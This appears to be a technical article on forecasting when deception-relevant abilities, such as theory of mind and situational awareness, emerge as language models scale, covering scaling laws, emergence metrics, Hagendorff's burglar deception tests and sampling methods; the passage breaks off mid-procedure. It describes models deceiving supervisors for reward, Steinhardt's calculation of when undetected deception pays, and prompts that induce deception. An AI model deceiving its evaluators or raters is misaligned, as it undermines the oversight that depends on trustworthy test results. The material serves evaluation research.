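# Forecasting when deception-relevant abilities will appear in larger language models

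## What is forecast, and why small models seem to lack it

A large language model needs certain skills before it can deceive people effectively, such as modelling what another person believes or distinguishing a test from real use. Small models score no better than chance on many tests of these skills, while some larger models score well. Forecasting deception-relevant abilities means measuring existing models and estimating how large a later model must be to pass such a test. Developers and outside evaluators want this estimate in advance because a model that can mislead its evaluators makes the results of every later test less reliable.

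Forecasting is difficult because larger models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly with size, but their scores on a particular task may stay at chance level across a wide range of sizes and then climb.

### The loss scaling law

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model works through a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average over all points is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability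 of e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) reach a lower loss, and they do so regularly enough for a formula. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, write the law for model size as

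L = cN^(−a) + L0

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary), and c and a are positive constants that researchers fit to measured losses. L0 is the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets it as an estimate of the randomness of the text itself, which even a perfect predictor could not remove. Subtract L0 from both sides and take logarithms, and the law becomes a straight line: log(L − L0) = log c − a·log N. A forecaster can fit the line to small models and extend it to a large one.

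The exponent a is small, about 0.35 according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of a DeepMind fit. At that value, increasing the parameters tenfold leaves 10^(−0.35), or 45%, of the part of the loss that depends on model size, and halving that part takes a model about seven times as large. The DeepMind fit also has a term of the same form for data, and the re-analysis raised its exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. With ten times the data, the old value leaves 52% of the data-dependent part and the new one 43%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three ways of counting a model's parameters gave much the same constants for the fit.

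The law works well, but it needs to be applied with care outside the conditions it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one training regime to another. Within a single training recipe, the law can be very reliable. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and the final losses followed the law even though the loss of the two largest sizes spiked during training.

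### Scores that stay at the floor

The law does not cover tasks. Most researchers now call this gap "emergent abilities", a term from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. This is the most widely used definition in the academic literature, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

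On a graph of score against scale, an emergent ability appears as a long flat stretch at the floor, followed by a climb. The floor is the chance or near-zero score at which a test can't be used to distinguish weak models from each other. On a test of simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models didn't leave the floor until 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP.

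A score no better than chance reveals little about what a model lacks. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But greater scale was enough: Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

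Wei and colleagues also looked beneath the floor. For six emergent tasks they measured the loss on the correct answers, and it improved among small models whose scores did not move at all. Something was getting better where the test registered nothing, though by their own account this neither explained the later climb nor located it. (Other researchers have since argued that the scoring rule itself produces much of the jump.)

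They also define an emergent ability as one that nobody can predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Taken strictly, this would rule out such forecasts by definition. The descriptive half of the definition is enough here, so a task is emergent if small models score at chance or zero and larger ones, past some scale, clearly do not. Whether a finer measurement on small models would have given warning is then an empirical question. Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter standard, under which an ability counts as emergent only if researchers can find a compact internal mechanism that explains it. That is reasonable for a theory of emergence, but forecasting test scores doesn't require it.

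### An early forecast about deception

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied this line of thought to deception in his essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), which offers two rules for guessing which abilities will emerge. The first is that, since the scaling law predicts that loss will keep falling, a skill that would lower loss and that models still lack is a good candidate. Arithmetic fits this rule because the training text contains sums. The second is that complicated strategies displace simple ones as models grow. For example, writing out intermediate steps before answering made small models worse at many problems and large models better.

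Steinhardt defined deception as fooling or manipulating the human supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better reward. He expected deception to increase as conversations grew longer, as models gained ways to act outside the chat window, and as developers collected more human feedback, which carries information about the raters' blind spots. He gave a probability of more than 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimization (planning over a wide range of actions) would both lead future models to exploit flaws in their reward.

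The essay also calculates how often deception must go undetected to earn more reward than honesty, which matters for anyone measuring deception. In its example, raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer they miss 6.5, and a blatant deception they catch 1. If a deception goes undetected with probability p, its expected reward is 6.5p + 1(1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above 5/5.5, or about 91%. A model optimized for this reward would go from never deceiving to always deceiving as its success rate rose from 90% to 92%. Steinhardt added that real success rates vary from one input to the next, so the frequency of deception would rise steeply rather than all at once.

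The essay's forecast is hard to score because it gives a direction and a probability but doesn't specify a test or a model size. Steinhardt also acknowledged that a useful skill might never appear, since other skills could reduce the loss instead. The essay's strongest part is the reward calculation, which shows how skill at deception could improve steadily for years while the observed rate of deception stayed at zero.

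### Ability and inclination

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, and places cases on a scale from behavioural to strategic. An invented citation is behavioural, because training rewarded text that looks like a citation, and producing it requires no model of the reader. Only strategic deception has preconditions to forecast. The model must have an objective, represent in some way that misleading the recipient would advance it, and choose its output on that basis.

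*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of risks and controls, groups these preconditions under perception, planning and performance. In terms of things one could test, they include:

- keeping track of the facts of a situation, such as where an object is and who moved it;
- modelling another's beliefs, known in psychology as theory of mind, including beliefs about the model's own plans;
- situational awareness, meaning a grasp of the model's own circumstances, such as whether it is in training, under test or in real use;
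- planning several steps ahead towards a goal;
- carrying the plan out in words or actions that the target accepts.

Each item on the list is an ability, something a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An inclination is what a model tends to do unasked. Each ability also has honest uses (a good teacher works out what a pupil wrongly believes), so a model may well acquire all of them without any inclination to deceive.

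Recent measurements support distinguishing how capable a model is from how often it deceives. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares how often AI agents deceive with and without an inducement, found no single relation between capability and deception. Under inducement, stronger models generally deceived less in tasks using software tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding tasks. Among models of similar coding ability, Anthropic's Claude models deceived more under inducement than OpenAI's GPT models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest the longer they reasoned before answering, even though longer reasoning usually also makes models better at difficult problems.

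There is also some evidence that ability and inclination are linked. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compared a game that rewards misleading messages with games that do not. Models that scored higher on a reasoning test tended to show a larger difference in misleading messages between the two. We would expect this from Steinhardt's calculation, since a better reasoner responds more to the incentive. But we can't use this link to work out how often a particular model will deceive. A forecast of ability therefore gives the scale at which effective deception becomes possible, while the inclination to deceive has to be tested separately.

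### Hagendorff's tests of 2023

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure deception-relevant abilities across several generations of models. In July 2023, Hagendorff tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. He wrote eight basic scenarios by hand to avoid material the models might have seen in training, then had GPT-4 produce 120 variants of each. He presented every variant with its two options in both orders, for a total of 1,920 items.

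Half of the items test the understanding of false beliefs. In one scenario, a cheap object is in one room and an expensive one in another, and only "you" know which is where. Someone looking for the expensive object asks for directions, you point to the wrong room, and the model must predict where the person will look. The other scenario uses a misleading label on a box instead of pointing. The remaining items test whether the model can act on this understanding. The person asking is now a burglar, the prompt specifies that you want to prevent the theft, and the model must choose which room to point to or which box to label.

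Each scenario has a first-order and a second-order form. In the second-order form, the other person already knows that you plan a trick, and in the deception tasks a friend tells you this before you act. The burglar will distrust your directions, so the deceptive move is to point to the room that holds the valuables. The table gives the percentage of correct or deceptive answers, with the pointing scenario before the slash and the label scenario after it.

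| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | 98.8 / 83.3 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
| Second-order false belief | 85.8 / 93.8 | 95.4 / 98.8 |
| First-order deception | 89.6 / 97.9 | 98.3 / 100 |
| Second-order deception | 5.8 / 3.3 | 11.7 / 62.1 |
| Second-order deception, with a prompt to think step by step | 3.3 / 3.8 | 70.0 / 72.9 |

The older models did far worse on the easier tasks. On false beliefs, BLOOM, an open model from 2022, averaged 54.8% and Google's FLAN-T5 averaged 46.5%, where guessing gives 50%. On deception, GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6% and text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, averaged 62.7%. Hagendorff counts all of these as chance and concludes that deception strategies were "non-existent in earlier LLMs". That conclusion is too strong for text-davinci-003. The standard error for 240 random guesses is about 3 percentage points, so 62.7% is well above chance,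 even allowing for similarities between task variants, and was an early sign of the ability.

On the second-order problems, an early GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, scored 48.3%, while ChatGPT, a much better model, scored under 6%. On a two-option test, a score that far below 50% comes from a consistent mistake. ChatGPT seems to have treated the second-order problem as the first-order one and pointed the burglar to the cheap object, as the burglar expected. So as models improved, scores fell from about chance almost to zero, then rose to 70% for GPT-4 with a helpful prompt. Anyone extrapolating from the first two scores would have forecast that the ability was disappearing.

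These tests measure only ability, and Hagendorff states that they cannot show how inclined models are to deceive in general. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, adds that the prompt supplies both the goal and the facts about who knows what. Success therefore shows that a model can reason from given facts to a given end, but leaves open whether any aim to deceive arose within the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly cautions that a model may read fictional scenarios that encourage deception as an instruction to play a deceptive character, though this doesn't invalidate a test of ability. When Hagendorff removed the stated goal, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the misleading option in 17.1% of cases on average. A prefix that encouraged ruthless self-interest then raised GPT-4's rate from 0.4% to 59.6% in the pointing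 scenario, which shows that a prompt can greatly change a model's apparent inclination to deceive without any change to the model itself.

This account is now out of date. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs and misdirection. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how models succeed at the classic task. Working mainly with a 14-billion-parameter model, they traced much of the performance to components that track whether any representation, such as an outdated photograph, still matches the present state of the world. This is a caution for forecasters, because a model can pass a false-belief test largely through mechanisms that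 aren't specific to reasoning about minds.

### Stating a target that a forecast can miss

Hagendorff's results show a change between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but not the model size at which it happened. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training compute, and the two models differ in much besides scale. A forecast needs a more precise definition of an ability's onset, which is the model scale at which success on a stated test first passes a stated threshold. The onset therefore depends on the test, the threshold, and how scale and success are measured.

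A forecast has to specify the exact wording of its test, because wording can change the scores. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 short false-belief stories. Half end with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the", and half with an action, such as John going to get the book. The word "thinks" raised scores when John's belief was false and lowered them when it was true, apparently because models have learned that "thinks" often signals a mistake. Larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the true-belief ones. The forecast target should require success on both, because a model could pass a test of false beliefs alone by always naming the object's original location.

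The predicted onset also depends on the accuracy threshold used to decide that a model has the ability. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on the same stories. Accuracy averaged 56.4%, the best models reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more percentage points. At that rate, raising the threshold from 70% to 78% moves the onset to models ten times larger. Accuracy also tracked size only loosely, as the best model had 13 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the largest.

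The choice of scale variable also matters. On subsets of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Wei and colleagues put the onset at 280 billion parameters for DeepMind's Gopher and 70 billion for its Chinchilla, yet both models took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The onsets therefore differ fourfold in parameters but coincide in compute. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) shows why parameters alone mislead. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the false-belief stories, whereas the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, trained on roughly ten times as much text, improved late in training. Compute reflects both model size and the amount of training text, but not the text's quality, and Wei and colleagues warn that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

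Finally, the target must specify the prompt, any tools and any post-training, which is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Adding one sentence about thinking step by step raised GPT-4's score on second-order deception in the pointing scenario from 11.7% to 70%. If the threshold for onset is 50%, GPT-4 passes it only with that sentence.

A usable target might be the training compute at which models first reach 75% correct on both the 48 stories in which the character has a false belief and the last sentence describes an action, and the 48 matching true-belief stories. The models would come from a model ladder (a series of models that one recipe produces at increasing sizes) and have no post-training. The prompt would be the story alone, with no worked examples and no tools. Two people who disagree about the onset can then each write down a number, and results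 from later models will show whose was closer.

### Why the whole appears later than its parts

Deceiving someone takes several skills at once. Suppose a task needs three skills, a failure in any one of them spoils the attempt, and failures are independent. If each skill works with probability p, the attempt succeeds with probability p³. When p is 50%, the attempt succeeds only 12.5% of the time. For it to succeed 50% of the time, each skill must work about 79% of the time (the cube root of 0.5). The last column below gives the expected score on a two-option test if the model guesses whenever any skill fails.

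| Success on each skill | All three succeed | Score on a two-option test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 67.2% |
| 79.4% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 86.5% |

A model that has each skill half the time therefore looks much like one that is guessing. Longer chains make the contrast sharper. With ten skills, each must work 93% of the time for the whole chain to work half the time.

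How much later the full ability appears depends on how fast its component skills improve. Suppose the log-odds of success at each skill, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 1 with every tenfold increase in training compute. The full ability reaches 50% when each skill reaches 79.4%. For a skill at 50%, that is a rise of 1.35 in log-odds, which takes about 22 times the compute. If the skills improve twice as fast, it takes just under 5 times the compute. A forecaster who tests the skills separately could hope to get that much warning.

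The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the three skills fail independently. If they all fail on the same difficult cases, the model succeeds at the whole task as often as at each part, and there is no delay. Real models only roughly follow the predicted order, in which the parts come before the whole. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Rivière and colleagues found that accuracy on plain facts, such as where the object was at the start and at the end, mostly rose earlier in training than accuracy on false beliefs, as expected. But the same model could not reliably report who had first put the object in its place, even though it tracked that character's beliefs best.

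A forecast built from component abilities must also use the right components. In the pointing scenario, GPT-4 answered 95.4% of the second-order belief questions correctly and chose the deceptive option in 98.3% of the first-order deception tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives a forecast of about 94% on second-order deception, but GPT-4 scored 11.7%. Hagendorff read the models' answers and found that the models often lost track of which object was in which room.

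## Scoring small models by log-probability

An exact-match test scores a model zero whether it nearly produces the right answer or produces nonsense. The log-probability of the right answer can distinguish these cases. Measuring it also takes little compute, because the evaluator reads the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers.

### How the score works

The evaluator fixes a reference answer in advance and splits it into tokens. Given the question, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token, and the evaluator records the probability of the reference answer's first token. The evaluator then adds that token to the text, whatever the model would have preferred, and records the probability of the second reference token, and so on to the end. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the recorded probabilities, so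 its logarithm is a sum:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability of one reference token given the question and the reference tokens before it. Dividing by L and changing the sign gives the average loss per token, which is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, measured only on the answer.

Suppose the answer is a four-digit number with one token per digit. A model that is only guessing gives each right digit a probability of 10%, so it gives the whole answer 0.01%. A better model gives each right digit 25% and the whole answer 0.4%. If each model answers 100 such questions once, the most likely score for both is zero, but the log-probabilities of the right answer are −9.2 and −5.5 (natural log). Because a language model gives every token at least some probability, log-probability can still separate models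 that get no questions right.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that steady improvement in token probabilities can produce the sudden jumps that other researchers call emergent. They assume that the loss per token on the answer, ℓ, follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

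ℓ = cN^(−a)

This is the scaling law for pretraining loss without the irreducible part, which suits a task such as addition, where only one answer is right. Since loss is a negative log-probability, the model gives each right token a probability p = e^(−ℓ). If an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, and if errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The calculation is the same as for a deception that needs several skills at once, with tokens in place of skills. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

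| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 63% | 0.46 | 1% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |

From the first row to the second, the probability p of getting each token right rises by 13 percentage points, and accuracy rises by less than one point. When p rises by another 27 points, accuracy rises by 34 points. The expected number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the increase in p throughout.

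A forecaster could use log-probability to extrapolate from the early, hidden part of this progress. Suppose the first row describes a model with 1 billion parameters and the second a model with 3 billion. Tripling the size has cut the loss by a third, so a is about 0.37. An accuracy of 50% requires each token to be right 93.3% of the time, which means a loss of 0.069, a tenth of the first model's. With that exponent, cutting the loss tenfold takes a model about 500 times as large, so the forecast onset is about 500 billion parameters. But a small error in the exponent can double the forecast: if the true value is 0.33, the onset is above 1,000 billion.

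### The experiments behind the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two 2-digit numbers or added two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy jumped with scale when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the right answer. Performance on that measure improved smoothly with scale.

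They also generated more test questions, because 100 questions are too few to measure an accuracy of 0.1%. On the larger tests, every model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts, even though that formula assumes token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. These were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the paper replaced multiple-choice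 grade with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. The paper also created jumps on purpose. In a series of networks that compress and reconstruct images, the error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images whose error was below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

Berti and colleagues object to the formula that the BIG-Bench analysis uses to detect emergence, which divides the total gain by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. They also point to tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, where discontinuities remain after a change of metric. The original paper is more cautious than its title. It says that language models may still have emergent abilities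 and that only some reported ones look like products of the analysis.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Scoring by log-probability instead of accuracy does not remove the jump in performance on some multiple-choice tests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that both scores stayed flat among weaker models and then climbed on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found the same pattern on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, with both the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. For such tasks, a forecaster who extends the flat part of either the log-probability curve or the accuracy curve will miss the onset.

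Snell and colleagues, who list deception among the capabilities policymakers need time to prepare for, add that the outcome of interest is often all-or-nothing. A lie may fail completely because of one detail. A smooth score helps forecasters see progress, but they still have to convert it into the probability of success.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds and tested on sums of unfamiliar length. It scored each model by the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which is a continuous measure, but the models still fell into separate clusters. A model ladder with one training run per size could therefore mislead, because a rerun of the same model might land in a different cluster.

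*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. The evidence seems to support this. The 2023 argument is strongest for long answers with exact grading. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests, because the answer may be a single letter, so no p^L term flattens the curve.

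### The wrong options move too

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict by following the calculation from log-probability to accuracy in five model families on twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability of the right option among all the tokens the model could produce. It then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer.

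For each question, they measured how closely the score at each step followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions with the raw log-probability. After rescaling, that share dropped to 40%, and it was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, one of the remedies in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost correlation.

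The rescaling step makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other 60% is split evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but incorrectly if one wrong option has all 60%. The log-probability of the right option is the same in both cases.

A false-belief story shows how this could affect a forecast about deception. Anna puts her keys in the basket, someone moves them to the box while she is out, and the model must predict where she will look. A small model might give "basket" a probability of 2% and "box" 1%, with the rest on words that don't fit. A larger model that has learned the answer must be one of the two containers might give "basket" 20% and "box" 30%. The log-probability of "basket", the right answer, has risen by 2.3, but the model's answer has changed to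 "box". The log-odds between the two words, ln(p_basket/p_box), would have fallen from 0.69 to −0.41.

These movements don't average out over a long test, because a shift matters only on questions where a wrong option is nearly as probable as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which is encouraging. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether these trends could be extrapolated.

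### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide two trends that cancel out. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks with emergent scores, meaning scores that stay flat and then jump as models scale up. They scored each question by −(1 − p)², where p is the rescaled probability of the right option, so 0 is the best score and −1 the worst. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump did on them.

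As models got larger, scores on easy questions rose, fell, then rose again and kept rising, while scores on hard questions fell first and rose later. In smaller models the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average stayed flat. The average jumped at about the scale where scores on easy questions stopped falling.

One easy question asks which of four foods is made from cacao seeds. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 37%. This rose to 71% for the 160-million-parameter model but was only 32% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Wu and Lo compare this pattern to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They suggest that hard questions involve a distractor, an easier task that models learn first and that leads to the wrong answer. One hard question asks where heat *doesn't* flow according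 to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one.

They turned this finding into a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Take only models below the jump and sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups by those models' average scores.
2. Plot the scores of the easy and hard groups against the logarithm of training compute. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group and a quadratic to the hard group.
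3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Fit a straight line that converts this score into accuracy, again using only the smaller models, and apply it to the forecast.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich used models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and forecast the coming rise. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the standard curve did reasonably well but did not show the rise accelerating. On an analogy task, the standard curve forecast no change, while Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise that was somewhat too large.

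These results are promising, but the method relied on knowing where the jump was, which a real forecaster wouldn't. Wu and Lo located it by eye, using the larger models, and then decided which models counted as smaller. When they repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs, most of the forecasts held up. The choice of curve matters more than the cutoff. A seventh-degree polynomial for the easy group, or a fourth- or sixth-degree one for the hard group, forecast poorly. A quadratic that fits a U shape must also rise eventually, so the method partly assumes the recovery it predicts. A fair test would include tasks where no rise followed, to count false alarms.

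Another concern is that the same models' results are used both to sort the questions by difficulty and to plot the curves. Even if the models were only guessing, with larger ones guessing more confidently, sorting the questions by how lucky those guesses were would create a gap between the two groups' scores, and the gap would close when new models were tested. Wu and Lo sorted questions the same way in three tasks where performance improves steadily and did not find the opposing trends, which suggests that sorting isn't the whole explanation.

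A forecaster can avoid the problem by grouping questions by type before testing any model. Tests of deception-relevant abilities offer natural groups, such as Kouwenhoven and colleagues' true- and false-belief stories. Averaging over both kinds of story would conceal two opposite trends. Hagendorff's second-order deception scores fall and later rise, resembling the U shape on hard questions. The distractor would be first-order deception, a simpler task that calls for the opposite move.

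### Converting loss into accuracy, and ranking weak models

Developers often use log-probability in a two-step forecast. They fit the loss on a task's reference answers against model size, fit accuracy against that loss, and combine the two fits to predict accuracy from model size. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) studied what makes such forecasts reliable, using 30 benchmarks and hundreds of open models. For each benchmark, it compared the spread of scores between models with the noise, meaning how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints. Noisier benchmarks had larger forecasting errors. On ARC Challenge, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints, so a forecaster who used only the final checkpoint could mistake noise for a trend. Replacing accuracy with a loss-based score made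 comparisons between small models more reliable and reduced forecasting error.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is the least reliable step. It can't be fitted if every available model has floor-level accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the Delphi model ladder faced this problem and took the conversion from outside models instead. Such a forecast depends on loss and accuracy having the same relationship in the outside models as in the models being forecast.

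The same paper, from November 2026, tested whether log loss can at least rank very weak models correctly. The researchers chose seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. They established the true order by sampling 4,096 answers to each AIME problem and 1,024 to each HLE problem. Then they ranked the models by their log loss on worked reference solutions.

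The paper measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Log loss had a tau of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. Seven models form 21 pairs, so log loss ordered 14 pairs correctly on AIME and 10 on HLE. Random guessing would typically get 10 or 11 right. Sampling only two answers per AIME problem ranked the models as well as log loss did. The paper's main method, which gives models part of the solution as a hint, did better on both tests.

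This was a hard test because the models were almost equally weak, and even their true order on HLE is debatable. Ranking them by whether they solved a problem at least once in 50 attempts had almost no correlation with ranking them by average accuracy (tau was 0.05). The log-loss result doesn't contradict Heineman and colleagues, whose small models shared an architecture and differed mainly in their training text. It suggests that log loss is much safer for following one model family as it grows than for comparing unrelated models. A model can get a poor log loss on a worked solution because it would have solved the problem or worded the solution differently.

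### Using the score on tests of deception

Differences in phrasing matter even more for deception, because a successful lie can be worded in many ways. Suppose a strong model misleads a buyer 60% of the time and spreads that probability evenly over 1,000 different sentences, so that each has a probability of 0.06%, or a log-probability of −7.4. A weak model misleads the buyer only 10% of the time, always with one of ten stock phrases, each with a probability of 1%, or a log-probability of −4.6. If the evaluator uses one of those phrases as the reference lie, the weak model gets the better score.

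The simplest remedy is to ask a question with a one-word answer, such as which room the burglar will look in. The evaluator can track the log-odds of the right word against the wrong one, and swap the rooms in half the items so that a general preference for one word cancels out. If the answer must be a sentence, the evaluator can write several reference lies and add their probabilities to get a lower bound on the model's chance of success. Neither approach works well in open conversation, where the evaluator has to sample whole attempts and check whether they mislead anyone.

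The other difficulty is that the probability of a deceptive answer depends on inclination as well as ability. Let t be the probability that the model tries to deceive, and q the probability that it picks a move that works when it tries. Ignoring lucky accidents, the probability of a successful deceptive answer is t × q. If t is 50% and q is 80%, that probability is 40%. If post-training that rewards honesty then lowers t to 1% and leaves q unchanged, the probability drops to 0.8%, and the log-probability from −0.9 to −4.8. On a graph, the model would appear to have lost an ability that it still has. Prompts can also shift t without any training, as Hagendorff's prefix about self-interest did.

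Having the model choose between two deceptive moves, only one of which would work, removes much of this effect. The moves have probabilities t × q and t × (1 − q), so their ratio is q/(1 − q) and t cancels. This assumes that a reluctant model avoids both moves equally, so the two should sound equally dishonest. Hagendorff's tasks don't meet this condition, but they allow a different check. Because the second-order trick is to tell the burglar the truth, training for honesty should lower the first-order score and raise the second-order one. A real loss of skill should lower both, at least in a model that had mastered both tasks.

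| Test format | Problem of wording | Problem of inclination | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word question about what someone believes | Removed | Mostly removed, since nobody asks for a lie | Using the belief to mislead |
| Choice between a deceptive move that works and one that fails | Removed | Reduced, since both moves are deceptive | Thinking of the move unaided |
| Several reference lies with their probabilities added | Reduced | Remains | Effective lies that are not on the list |
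| Any of these on models without post-training | Unchanged | Reduced, since no honesty training has taken place | Skill gained in post-training |

The best starting point for a forecast from a model ladder is probably to ask models without post-training the one-word belief question and fit separate log-odds trends for true and false beliefs. This largely avoids both problems, but it measures only one component of deception.

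## Sampling until the model succeeds

To measure skill in open conversation, an evaluator has to count how often the model succeeds. A small model may succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, and a test with one attempt per question will almost always record its success rate as zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by sampling answers until one passes, a method they call PassUntil.

### The procedure

For each question, PassUntil works as follows:

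1. Sample one answer at random from the model and check it straight away with an automatic test.
2. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. Record the total number of attempts, K, and score the question r/K.
4. Stop if K reaches a cap. The cap was 100,000 on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

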